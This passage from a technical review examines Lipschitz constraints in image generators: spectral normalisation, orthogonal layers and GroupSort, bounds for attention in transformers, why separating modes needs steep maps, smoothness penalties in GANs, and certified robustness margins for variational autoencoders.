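Convolutions cause a larger discrepancy. Miyato and colleagues reshape each convolution's weights into a matrix and normalise that matrix, but the convolution applies it to overlapping patches, which can increase the norm. For example, a 3 × 3 filter whose nine weights are all 1/3 has a norm of 1 when reshaped, yet it triples the brightness of a uniform image. The overlap can multiply the norm by up to 3 for a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, and by up to 2 for a 4 × 4 filter that moves two pixels at a time. Their standard network has four layers of the first kind and three of the second, so even perfect power iteration guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant of the seven convolutions together is at most $3^4\times2^3=648$.

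Many networks described as Lipschitz therefore have no certificate for the stated constant. An engineer can still obtain a valid bound after training by computing a guaranteed upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant and multiplying the results. This is practical because it only has to be done once.

Orthogonal layers set all singular values to 1, whereas spectral normalisation fixes only the largest. A square orthogonal matrix preserves every length, so small signals do not fade as they pass through many layers, but the network can no longer suppress unhelpful directions by shrinking them. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) compared seven weight constraints on a small CIFAR-10 classifier. Pushing all singular values towards 1 kept the norms on target, but only spectral normalisation and two methods that cap large singular values came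 within 1 per cent of the baseline's accuracy. A common shortcut adds the penalty $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$ to the training loss. This encourages orthogonality but does not enforce it, so it does not guarantee a Lipschitz bound of 1.

Constrained weights also make ReLU less useful. Dividing both matrices in the earlier example by $\sqrt2$ gives each a norm of 1, but the network then computes $|x|/2$, which is only half as steep as the constraint allows. To keep a slope of 1, every layer must preserve the size of a change in the input, so ReLU must not switch off any unit that carries part of that change. If this holds for all inputs, ReLU has no effect and the network is linear, so no weights that satisfy the constraint can make it compute $|x|$.

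GroupSort avoids the problem by dividing the hidden units into groups and sorting the values within each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of a small change. In the example, sorting turns the hidden values $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$ into $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the output matrix $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ then gives exactly $|x|$. Both matrices have norm 1. Hotegni and colleagues describe GroupSort as a way to retain expressive power under a Lipschitz constraint, but sorting alone does not limit the weights.

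### Penalties during training

A gradient penalty discourages steepness at selected points. For a network $D$ with a single output, the usual form is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla D(\hat x)\|_2-1)^2\big]$$

where each $\hat x$ lies on a straight line between a real image and a generated one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The penalty measures the slope of the whole network, so it avoids the looseness of the layer product. But as *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) explains, it acts only where it is applied, whereas spectral normalisation acts on the whole input space. Miyato and colleagues add that the penalised points shift as the generator changes, which can destabilise training, and that each gradient calculation requires another forward and backward pass.

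Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation replaces the gradient with a search. At each training point, an algorithm looks for a perturbation $\delta$ with a high gain, and the loss then penalises the gain that it finds. Hotegni and colleagues adapt this to the velocity field of a flow model with a hinge penalty, which in its simplest form is

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\|v(z+\delta,t)-v(z,t)\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}-\tau\right)$$

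The penalty is zero as long as the gain stays below the threshold $\tau$. The method searches at several perturbation sizes because a network can be flat around a point and steep slightly further away, which the gradient at that point would not reveal. It also samples points across all flow times, so training does not require a full generation run. Like adversarial training, the method uses an inner search, but it penalises a disproportionate change in the output, whether or not the output is wrong.

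| Method | What it constrains | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Exact spectral normalisation | Largest singular value of each layer | A bound on every input, often a loose one |
| Spectral normalisation with a few power iterations | An estimate of that value | Nothing until someone computes a valid upper bound |
| Exactly orthogonal layers | All singular values of each layer | A bound on every input |
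| GroupSort | The activation | A constant of 1 for the activation alone |
| Gradient penalty | Slope at sampled points | Nothing |
| Adversarial Lipschitz regularisation | Gain of the perturbations found | Nothing |

Hotegni and colleagues added a penalty because they consider global layer-wise bounds too restrictive. The penalty can target steep regions that the data reach, but it does not apply to any steep region that the search misses.

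### Why GANs bound the discriminator

Lipschitz constraints have long been used in image generation, but mostly for a purpose other than robustness. A Wasserstein GAN trains its generator to reduce the Wasserstein distance between generated and real images, which is roughly the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A standard formula expresses this distance as a maximum over 1-Lipschitz functions, and the discriminator approximates the function that attains the maximum. The review *Deep Generative Modelling* (2021) therefore calls the constraint essential for Wasserstein GANs.

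Miyato and colleagues also apply spectral normalisation to discriminators in other GANs. If the real and generated images do not overlap, an unconstrained discriminator can separate them perfectly, and its output can become flat around them. Its gradient then gives the generator no direction in which to improve. The table shows the FID for their standard convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a more varied set of photographs.

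| Constraint on the discriminator | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping, which caps the size of each weight | 42.6 | 64.2 |
| Gradient penalty with the Wasserstein loss | 40.2 | 55.1 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 29.0 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | 29.3 | 53.1 |

With a deeper residual network, spectral normalisation produced better image quality than the orthogonality penalty, scoring 21.7 against 23.8 on CIFAR-10 and 40.1 against 42.4 on STL-10 (lower is better). Miyato and colleagues put no Lipschitz constraint on the generator's weights.

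A smooth discriminator does not imply a smooth generator. If $D$ is 1-Lipschitz and $G$ is the generator, then

$$|D(G(z_1))-D(G(z_2))|\le\|G(z_1)-G(z_2)\|$$

This is a lower limit on how far apart the two pictures are, whereas robustness requires an upper limit. The discriminator also receives only the pictures, not the noise that produced them, so its loss, like the FID, would stay the same if neighbouring noise inputs came to produce unrelated pictures, as long as the overall distribution of pictures did not change.

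### Why ordinary attention has no global bound

Many recent diffusion and flow models use a transformer to predict noise or velocity. The transformer represents patches of the image or latent as vectors called tokens. Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average over all tokens. To get the weights, it computes a "query" vector from one token and a "key" vector from another, takes their dot product as a score, and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

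Kim and colleagues prove that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the tokens can be arbitrarily large. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number:

$$f_i=\sum_jP_{ij}x_j,\qquad P_{ij}\propto e^{a\,x_ix_j}$$

With $a=1$ and three tokens of values $0$, $c$ and $-c$, the zero token has a score of zero with every token, so it weights all three equally. If its value changes slightly, the weight shifts towards one of the distant tokens. The derivative of its output with respect to its own value is $\tfrac13+\tfrac23c^2$, which is 67 for $c=10$ and 6,667 for $c=100$. Since $c$ can be arbitrarily large, no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

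Limiting the tokens to a fixed range makes an attention layer's Lipschitz constant finite. However, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) report in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the known bounds grow with the number and size of the tokens. Composing several layers then requires limiting the range of inputs to each one. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs attention layers with a constant of 1, but the step size permitted in each layer depends on the range of its inputs.

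Kim and colleagues instead replace the dot product with a distance, so the weights become

$$P_{ij}\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i^\top W^Q-x_j^\top W^K\|_2^2}{\sqrt{D/H}}\right)$$

where $D$ is the token dimension, $H$ is the number of attention heads, and $W^Q$ and $W^K$ produce the queries and keys. A distant token now receives an exponentially small weight, which outweighs its size. The proof requires $W^Q=W^K$, because with different matrices one can again place distant tokens so that all weights are equal.

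The resulting constant is finite but may still be large. For one head with 64 dimensions, 1,024 tokens and weight matrices of norm 1, Kim and colleagues' formula gives an $\ell_2$ bound of about 75 for a single layer. Dividing the layer's output by its bound is possible but worsens performance. Kim and colleagues measured this effect in character-level language models, but not in image generators, using the negative log-likelihood on test text, where lower is better. With eight layers, the score was 1.017 for ordinary attention, 1.024 for distance-based attention and 1.079 after division by the bound. The bounded versions trained stably with up to 18 layers at a fixed learning rate, whereas ordinary attention failed beyond 10.

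Another approach normalises the queries and keys to a fixed size, which stops the attention scores from growing without limit. This alone does not bound the layer's Lipschitz constant, because the layer still averages the original tokens, whose size is not limited. In the three-token example, normalising the queries and keys reduces the growth from $c^2$ to $c$. A global bound also requires limiting the vectors that the layer averages, for example by normalising the tokens before the attention layer.

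Normalisation layers can also have very large or infinite Lipschitz constants. RMSNorm, a common type, divides a vector by $\sqrt{m+\epsilon}$, where $m$ is the mean of its squared entries and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Near zero, its slope is $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, or 1,000 for $\epsilon=10^{-6}$. Without $\epsilon$, it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues note that the official code for LipsFormer, an earlier transformer designed to be Lipschitz, sets $\epsilon$ to zero when it normalises queries and keys, which may rule out any bound.

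### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse and colleagues constrained the weights of transformers with up to 145 million parameters throughout training. They removed the normalisation layers and scaled the attention scores by $1/d$, where $d$ is the query dimension, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt d$. With this scaling, attention has a Lipschitz constant of 1 when the tokens have a root-mean-square size of at most 1 and the layer's output is multiplied by $1/3$.

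They also changed the residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. In the usual form $x+\mathrm{block}(x)$, a block with a constant of 1 can double a perturbation, so 24 blocks allow growth by a factor of nearly 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues use

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x)$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. This mixture keeps a constant of 1 if the block has one.

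The table gives their results for predicting the next token of internet text. They calculate the bounds from the weight norms and measure distance by the largest root-mean-square change in any token.

| Model | Calculated Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| Weight norms limited to 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
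| LipsFormer | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 0.7 billion |
| Weight norms limited to 8, with large singular values capped | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| Weight norms limited to 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

A bound of $10^{264}$ is useless as a certificate, and the model with that bound needed four times as much training data to match the baseline. In practice, it was much more stable than the bound suggests. On one batch of text, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The bound of 10 is small enough to be informative, but the model with that bound lost almost half of the baseline's accuracy. It also relied on power iteration estimates to limit the weights, so its bound is only as reliable as those estimates.

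The trade-off was milder in a small transformer trained on Shakespeare. With a Lipschitz bound below 2, the model reached a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger baseline that Newhouse and colleagues say may be poorly tuned. None of these transformers generates images, so the results do not show how much a similar bound would worsen FID.

Newhouse and colleagues trained and attacked two simpler networks, both CIFAR-10 classifiers without attention. Each was about 45 per cent accurate on clean images, but their calculated Lipschitz bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8. As the attacks grew stronger, the classifier with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly. This supports using Lipschitz bounds in classifiers, where robustness means keeping the same label.

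### A partly Lipschitz diffusion transformer

In *Terminal Velocity Matching*, Zhou, Parger and colleagues (2025) apply some of these ideas to large image generators. They train a flow model to jump between any two times in one step, so that it can produce an image in one to four network evaluations. The training loss compares the velocity at the end of each jump with the velocity the model predicts there. They prove that a weighted version of this loss, up to a constant, limits the Wasserstein distance between generated and real images, provided the velocity network is Lipschitz. Standard diffusion transformers are not Lipschitz, and in the paper's experiments, one transformer's internal values jumped sharply during training.

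Zhou and colleagues made four changes to the architecture and its initial weights:

- RMSNorm on the queries and keys.
- RMSNorm without learned parameters in place of LayerNorm, another normalisation layer.
- RMSNorm on the scale and shift values through which the time label controls each layer.
- Initial weights with controlled spectral norms in all linear layers except those that process the time label.

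LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it rescales. Zhou and colleagues describe it as not Lipschitz, but Kim and colleagues prove that it is. They probably disagree because their definitions differ on whether to include a positive $\epsilon$.

These changes kept the internal values smooth, but they do not bound the whole network, because the norms of the linear layers are controlled only at the start and can grow during training. Zhou and colleagues call this partial control and found it sufficient for stable training.

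On 256 × 256 pixel ImageNet images, the model reached an FID of 3.29 with one evaluation, compared with 3.43 for MeanFlow, a competing one-step method. A version trained with weaker guidance reached 1.99 with four evaluations, compared with 2.27 for a standard diffusion transformer using 500. At 512 × 512 pixels, the scores were 4.32 with one evaluation and 2.94 with four. The architecture changes increased the time per training step from 0.86 to 0.95 seconds and the memory per processor from 59.5 to 71.4 gigabytes.

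Zhou and colleagues report no attacks or measurements of gain. They also do not compare FID with and without the Lipschitz changes, so the scores reflect the whole method. As Hotegni and colleagues point out, the theorem concerns the distance between two distributions of images and does not limit how much a single image changes when its input changes.

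## Why a small Lipschitz constant can lower image quality

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a generator's output can change for a given change in its input, including the changes needed to produce different kinds of picture. Pictures of cats and pictures of lorries form separate clusters, or modes, and the gap between them contains mostly meaningless blends. Gaussian noise has no such gap, so a generator has to create one by stretching the noise. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove that single-pass generators, including GAN generators and VAE decoders, need a large Lipschitz constant to fit well-separated modes.

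### Crossing a gap between two modes

Suppose the real data are single numbers, half of them at or below −2 and half at or above 2, so an empty gap of width 4 separates two equal modes. A generator with a Lipschitz constant of 4 then needs an interval of noise values at least 1 wide to cross the gap. If it produces both modes equally often, the narrowest such interval runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and the roughly 38 per cent of standard Gaussian noise that falls there produces samples in the gap. With a constant of 40, the interval can be as narrow as 0.1, and only about 4 per cent of samples land in the gap.

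A generator can also avoid the gap by rarely producing samples from one of the modes. If the generator with a constant of 4 crosses the gap at noise values between 3 and 4, only 0.1 per cent of its samples fall in the gap, but nearly all the others belong to the same mode. Every picture might look fine even though the samples would not represent half of the real data.

Salmona and colleagues measure the mismatch by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For data in two separate modes, they prove that

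$$d_{TV}\ \ge\ \int_{\Phi^{-1}(\lambda)}^{\Phi^{-1}(\lambda)+D/(2L)}\varphi(t)\,dt$$

where:

- $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the generated and the real data.
- $\lambda$ is the share of real data in the larger mode.
- $D$ is the shortest distance between the modes.
- $L$ is the generator's Lipschitz constant.
- $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density, and $\Phi^{-1}(\lambda)$ is the value below which a fraction $\lambda$ of Gaussian noise lies.

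The integral is the probability that Gaussian noise lands in a strip of width $D/(2L)$. In the example with $L=4$, the strip runs from 0 to 0.5 and the bound is 0.19. This is half of the 38 per cent above because the proof includes only the samples in half of the gap. Salmona and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight. The smallest distance any generator with $L=4$ can achieve here is 0.34, when it crosses the gap between noise values of 0 and 1. It then puts 50 per cent of its samples in one mode, 34 per cent in the gap and 16 per cent in the other.

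Missing a rare mode causes little error, so the bound falls to 0.008 with a 99 to 1 split. A larger latent code does not help, because the formula does not depend on the number of noise inputs. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Of all the ways to divide Gaussian noise into two regions of given probability, a flat boundary has the least noise close to it, and that amount is the same in any dimension. However, the distance $D$ probably grows with the number of pixels, and the required Lipschitz constant grows with $D$.

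No finite Lipschitz constant allows a perfect fit if the gap between the modes is empty. If the modes are two equal Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres $D$ apart, some data fall between them, and an exact fit requires $L\ge\sigma\exp(D^2/8\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma=1$, this lower bound is 90 for centres 6 apart and about $5\times10^{21}$ for centres 20 apart.

### The experiments on digits

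Salmona and colleagues first trained a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model of similar size on 50,000 numbers drawn from two such Gaussians. With the centres 20 apart, the VAE produced both modes but also many samples between them. The GAN produced few such samples but missed parts of the real distribution, while the diffusion model avoided both faults. When they applied spectral normalisation to the GAN's generator, it produced only one of the two modes. A gradient penalty that allowed Lipschitz constants of about 5, 15 and 25 restored the second mode, but the higher constants made the GAN more likely to miss part of the data.

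The image experiments used 10,000 noisy copies of each of two pictures, a 3 and a 7, from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide. The VAE and the GAN failed to reproduce the noisy copies. The diffusion model reproduced them without blending the digits, but in the wrong proportions.

The three models did better on the full set of real 3s and 7s in MNIST, perhaps because these modes lie closer together. The VAE still blended digits, the GAN's output was less varied than the data, and the diffusion model again got only the proportions wrong.

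Whether collections of photographs have such gaps is an open question. Salmona and colleagues suggest that face datasets may have a single mode, since one-pass generators do well on them. In *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2023) argue that varied datasets have separate modes. They clustered CIFAR-10 images by their features in CLIP, a pretrained image model, and a linear classifier could tell the clusters apart with 93.9 per cent accuracy. This is weak evidence of a gap, because their clustering method, K-means, draws flat boundaries between clusters even in data with a single mode.

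Their analysis of generators with several modes is more informative. The generator divides the latent space into one region per mode, and noise near a border between regions produces pictures that belong to no mode. If the Lipschitz constant is fixed and the $m$ modes are small, equally likely and a fixed distance apart, the unavoidable share of such pictures grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log m}$.

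The best division has the shortest borders, weighted by how much noise lies near them. If $m$ is at most one more than the number of latent dimensions, this division consists of equal cones that meet at the origin, like the three blades of a propeller when $m=3$. Issenhuth and colleagues trained a GAN on three MNIST digits with a three-dimensional latent space, and the regions in that space came close to this shape.

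### How many moderate steps make one steep map

Diffusion models avoid the limit on a single network, but the theorem still applies to the whole sampler. If 50 steps each stretch a difference by a factor of 1.077 in the same direction, together they stretch it by a factor of about 40. Salmona and colleagues' sampler took 1,000 steps, so a factor of about 1.05 per step would be enough to reach the constant of $5\times10^{21}$. They found that the diffusion network itself had a small Lipschitz constant compared with the GAN's generator. In a flow model, where total growth is at most $e^\rho$, a constant of 40 requires an average $\rho$ of at least 3.7.

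Bounding each step tightly enough to guarantee stability from noise to image would therefore also prevent the model from separating the modes. A good generator has to be sensitive to some small changes in its starting noise. If a deterministic sampler produces two kinds of picture equally often and nothing in between, the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least 68 per cent of starting noises lie within an $\ell_2$ distance of 1 from a noise that yields the other kind. For noise consisting of 16,384 numbers, a distance of 1 is a root-mean-square change of only 0.008 per number. A random perturbation of this length would typically move the noise only about 0.008 towards a flat border, so tests with random directions, such as those of Song and colleagues, can easily miss this sensitivity.

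For samplers that add fresh noise at each step, the same limit applies to all their random draws together. The starting noise alone may have little influence on which mode the picture ends up in.

A model that starts from a photograph doesn't have to create all the distance between its outputs, because photographs of different people are already some distance apart. It still has to restore any distance that was lost. If blurring reduces the distance between two pictures from 4 to 0.5, a model that restores both exactly needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 8. A low constant may therefore be enough for restoration when the damage is mild.

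Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, measured the steepness of whole samplers that generate movements instead of pictures. They trained flow-based models on four navigation tasks, each with several valid routes. The table gives the steepness of the map from noise to movement, divided by the distance between routes. It also gives the share of invalid routes when the team gradually changed the noise from a value that produces one valid route to a value that produces another.

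| Task | Valid routes | Steepness relative to distance | Invalid share between routes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | Negligible | 1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | Negligible | 0.99 |
| Radial | 16 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The steeper models had fewer invalid routes, as we would expect from the theorem. But they also had fewer routes to learn, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of steepness.

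A one-step generator cannot spread the stretching over many steps. In *One-Shot Generative Flows*, Tsimpos, Sharp and Marzouk (2026) study flows that move every sample in a straight line at constant speed, so that a single evaluation of the velocity gives the exact result. If the model learns from randomly paired noise and data, and the velocity must be Lipschitz, such flows exist between any two Gaussians but not for data with sufficiently well-separated modes. A developer can avoid this limit by first working out which noise sample should go with which image, but that takes extra computation, and the resulting map from noise to image must still be steep.

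### When a single denoising step has to be steep

Dividing the work into many steps does not always keep the denoiser itself gentle. Take data that equal $+a$ or $-a$ with equal probability, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. Given a noisy value $x$, the odds of $+a$ against $-a$ are $e^{2ax/s^2}$. The ideal denoiser returns the average of the two values weighted by these odds, which is

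$$D(x)=a\tanh\!\left(\frac{ax}{s^2}\right)$$

The slope of the denoiser $D$ at zero is $a^2/s^2$, or 100 when $a=1$ and $s=0.1$. Smaller sampling steps reduce the effect of this slope. A deterministic step that lowers the noise level from $s$ to $s'$ returns $(s'/s)\,x+(1-s'/s)\,D(x)$. Near zero, a step from 0.1 to 0.09 therefore multiplies small differences in $x$ by 10.9, while a step from 0.1 to 0.099 multiplies them by about 2.

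Suppose a Lipschitz constraint limits the denoiser's slope to 10. At $x=0.05$, the ideal output is 0.9999, but the constrained denoiser can return at most 0.5 if it treats $+1$ and $-1$ symmetrically. If these values stand for two pictures, an output of 0.5 is a blend of three parts of the first picture and one part of the second. Every input between −0.1 and 0.1 gives some blend of the two.

At this noise level, noised real data almost never fall so close to zero, because the noise would have to be about nine standard deviations from its mean. Smoothing the denoiser there would therefore barely raise its training loss. The smoothing matters only if errors in earlier steps leave the sampling state between the modes, where the ideal denoiser's steep slope would push it towards one of them.

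*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) found such errors even without a Lipschitz constraint. Diffusion models trained on a mixture of Gaussians learned a smooth version of the step-shaped denoiser and generated samples between modes. No such samples appeared when the sampler used the exact score. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes sharpening the score between modes, which is the opposite of what a Lipschitz constraint does.

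In *Unraveling the Smoothness Properties of Diffusion Models*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2024) derive an upper bound on how steep the score can be (its Lipschitz constant) when the data is a mixture of Gaussians. The bound rises as the narrowest Gaussian gets narrower, but it does not depend on the number of Gaussians. It applies only where the data density exceeds a chosen minimum, and it grows rapidly as that minimum falls, so it is of little use in a nearly empty gap between Gaussians.

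Some smoothing is also useful. A denoiser that is exactly optimal for a finite training set treats every training picture as a separate mode and can only reproduce those pictures. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, shows that smoothing the score lets a model generate new points between training examples. In Chen's main setting, the training points lie evenly along a line, so the points between them are plausible. But a Lipschitz constraint applies equally to gaps like the one between a cat and a lorry, where the same smoothing would be harmful.

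### When smoother GANs produced better pictures

Researchers have also improved GANs by controlling the Jacobian of the generator's map from latent code to image. Odena, Buckman and colleagues (*Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?*, 2018) trained ten GANs on MNIST that differed only in their random starting weights. In about half of them, the generator became and remained far more sensitive to changes in some latent directions than in others. These GANs scored worse and often left out a digit.

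As a remedy, Odena and colleagues introduced Jacobian clamping. It moves each latent code a distance of 1 in a random direction and penalises the generator if the gain $Q$ falls outside the range from 1 to 20:

$$\big(\max(Q,20)-20\big)^2+\big(\min(Q,1)-1\big)^2$$

With clamping, nine of ten runs on CIFAR-10 and all ten on STL-10 avoided the poor outcome. Average quality improved, but the best runs were no better than before. Odena and colleagues also built a generator with a well-behaved Jacobian that mostly produced fours and nines, so such a Jacobian does not guarantee good coverage of the data.

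Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, used a related penalty for StyleGAN2, a GAN for high-resolution pictures. StyleGAN2 first converts the random code into an intermediate code $w$ and then turns $w$ into a picture. Their path-length regularisation adds the penalty

$$\mathbb{E}_{w,y}\big(\|J_w^{\top}y\|_2-a\big)^2$$

where $J_w$ is the Jacobian from $w$ to the picture, $y$ is random noise in the shape of a picture, and $a$ is a running average of the lengths $\|J_w^{\top}y\|_2$. The penalty encourages steps of equal length in $w$ to change the picture by equal amounts. The table shows its effect when they changed nothing else. Path length is the average perceptual change for small latent steps, measured with LPIPS, and recall is the share of real data that the generator can produce.

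| Dataset | Penalty | FID | Path length | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | No | 4.38 | 158.0 | 0.427 |
| FFHQ faces | Yes | 4.34 | 122.5 | 0.418 |
| LSUN cars | No | 2.83 | 981.6 | 0.493 |
| LSUN cars | Yes | 3.43 | 651.2 | 0.452 |

FID hardly changed for faces but became clearly worse for cars, a more varied dataset. FID may understate the benefit, though. Karras and colleagues compared two generators of cat pictures with the same FID of 8.53 but path lengths of 924 and 387, and the smoother one (387) more often produced recognisable cats. The two also differed in architecture, so smoothness may not be the only cause. Karras and colleagues suggest that GAN training tends to squeeze bad pictures into small regions of latent space where the output changes rapidly. They also warn against simply minimising path length, since a generator could do that by always producing the same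 picture.

These improvements are compatible with the theorem because neither penalty forces the Lipschitz constant to be small. Jacobian clamping compares codes a distance of 1 apart, so it does not penalise a sudden jump between modes as long as the pictures differ by no more than 20. Path-length regularisation keeps the slope close to an average, which can be as high as training requires. It also does not constrain the network that produces $w$, so that network can do some of the stretching. The theorem limits the best possible fit, and much of the gain, at least in Odena and colleagues' experiments, came instead from avoiding failed training runs.

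Karras and colleagues also tried spectral normalisation, which worsened StyleGAN2's FID from 2.83 to 2.98 when they applied it to the discriminator and to 3.40 when they added it to the generator. This is poor evidence on Lipschitz bounds, however, because StyleGAN2 rescales the weights of its main layers. The rescaling cancels the normalisation there, so the normalisation affected only the layers that output colours.

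Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022), in *StyleGAN-XL*, report that regularisation helps on datasets with one mode, such as faces, but can do harm on datasets with many. When they trained a StyleGAN generator on ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, path-length regularisation made training unstable and sometimes made it diverge. They solved this by applying the penalty only after the model had trained on 200,000 images. Since delaying the penalty was enough, the instability probably came from smoothing the generator before it had learned to separate the modes, rather than from a conflict between the penalty and the finished generator.

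## Lipschitz bounds and adversarial training in autoencoders

An autoencoder runs its encoder and decoder once each, so a Lipschitz bound for it is the product of only two constants, whereas a bound for a diffusion sampler may need fifty or a thousand. This makes autoencoders one of the easier kinds of generator to certify. Their robustness also matters for latent diffusion models, which use an autoencoder to encode the photographs they edit.

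### How a perturbed picture changes its reconstruction

The encoder of a VAE computes a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every number in the latent code of a picture $x$. It then draws the code at random:

$$z=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\odot\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The decoder $g$ turns $z$ into the reconstruction. A perturbation $\delta$ of the picture can change the mean, the standard deviation or both. Suppose that $\mu$ has a Lipschitz constant of $b$, that $g$ has a constant of $a$, and that $\sigma$ is the same for every picture. If the runs with and without the perturbation use the same $\eta$, the noise cancels and

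$$\|g(z_\delta)-g(z)\|\le a\,\|\mu(x+\delta)-\mu(x)\|\le ab\,\|\delta\|$$

A large gain therefore requires an encoder that moves the code far and a decoder that is steep in that direction.

*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) uses two attacks, both with a limit on the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation $\delta$. In a latent space attack, the attacker chooses a target image and searches for a $\delta$ that gives $x+\delta$ nearly the same distribution of codes as the target. The search uses only the encoder, but the decoder then outputs an image similar to the target. In a maximum damage attack, the attacker has no target and searches for the $\delta$ that changes the reconstruction most.

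### A certificate with a probability attached

A VAE's output has to move with its input, so a certificate can only limit the size of the change. It must also allow for chance, since the encoder draws new noise on every run. Barrett and colleagues therefore call a VAE robust to $\delta$ at $x$ if

$$P\big[\|g(z_\delta)-g(z)\|_2\le r\big]>p$$

where $r$ is the tolerated change in the reconstruction, $p$ is the required probability, and the two codes use independent noise. The robustness margin at $x$ is the largest $R$ for which every perturbation shorter than $R$ satisfies this condition.

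When $\sigma$ is fixed, a guaranteed margin follows from a short calculation. The average squared distance between the two codes is $\|\mu(x+\delta)-\mu(x)\|^2+2\|\sigma\|^2$, which is at most $b^2\|\delta\|^2+2\|\sigma\|^2$. The reconstructions can differ by more than $r$ only if the codes lie more than $r/a$ apart. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the average squared distance divided by $(r/a)^2$. Setting that ratio to $1-p$ and solving for $\|\delta\|$ gives a margin that holds for every picture. Barrett and colleagues state it as

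$$R\ \ge\ \frac1b\sqrt{(1-p)\frac{r^2}{a^2}-4\|\sigma\|^2}$$

Their bound has a 4 where the calculation above gives 2, because their proof uses a looser estimate that also holds when $\sigma$ varies between pictures. They derive a second bound from the tail of the chi-squared distribution, and the larger of the two applies.

Halving the encoder's constant $b$ doubles the margin. The decoder's constant $a$ also determines how much encoder noise the guarantee allows. Once $\|\sigma\|$ reaches $\sqrt{1-p}\,r/2a$, the formula gives no margin, because even without a perturbation, two runs on the same picture might differ by too much. If the encoder chooses $\sigma$ for each picture, the margin also depends on the Lipschitz constant of $\sigma$ and varies from picture to picture.

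The table applies the formula to MNIST digits with $r=8$, $p=0.5$ and $\|\sigma\|=0.1$, the values that Barrett and colleagues used in their main attack experiment.

| Constant of encoder and decoder | Guaranteed margin ($\ell_2$) | Root-mean-square change per pixel, in brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

These guarantees are weak. A tolerance of $r=8$ on a picture of 28 × 28 pixels is a root-mean-square change of about 73 brightness levels, and the VAE has to stay within it in only half of the draws. The guarantees are weak partly because the Lipschitz bound is looser than necessary. The decoder ends in a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Barrett and colleagues assign it a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope never exceeds 1/4. Using 1/4 would make the margins in the table at least four times larger without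 changing the network.

### Imposing the constants

To give a network of $K$ layers a Lipschitz constant of $M$, Barrett and colleagues make every weight matrix orthonormal, use GroupSort as the activation and multiply each layer's output by $M^{1/K}$. For $M=5$ and three layers, that factor is 1.71. They orthonormalise the weights with Björck's method, which repeats

$$W\leftarrow W\Big(I+\tfrac12\big(I-W^\top W\big)\Big)$$

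Each round turns a singular value $s$ into $s(3-s^2)/2$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. For any starting value between 0 and 2, the result is at most 1 in absolute value, so stopping early still leaves a valid bound, unlike with power iteration. Barrett and colleagues ran 3 rounds at first and 50 in the final phase of training.

Their networks were small enough to train on a 2017 laptop. The encoder and decoder had three fully connected layers with 512 hidden units, and the latent code had 10 numbers. The data were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

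### What the certified autoencoders withstood

To estimate the actual margin for a picture, Barrett and colleagues start with a large perturbation limit and run several maximum damage attacks from random starting points. If any attack succeeds, they lower the limit and try again. Because an attack can miss the worst perturbation, this procedure tends to overestimate the margin. The estimates were always above the guaranteed margins, as they should be, and often far above them.

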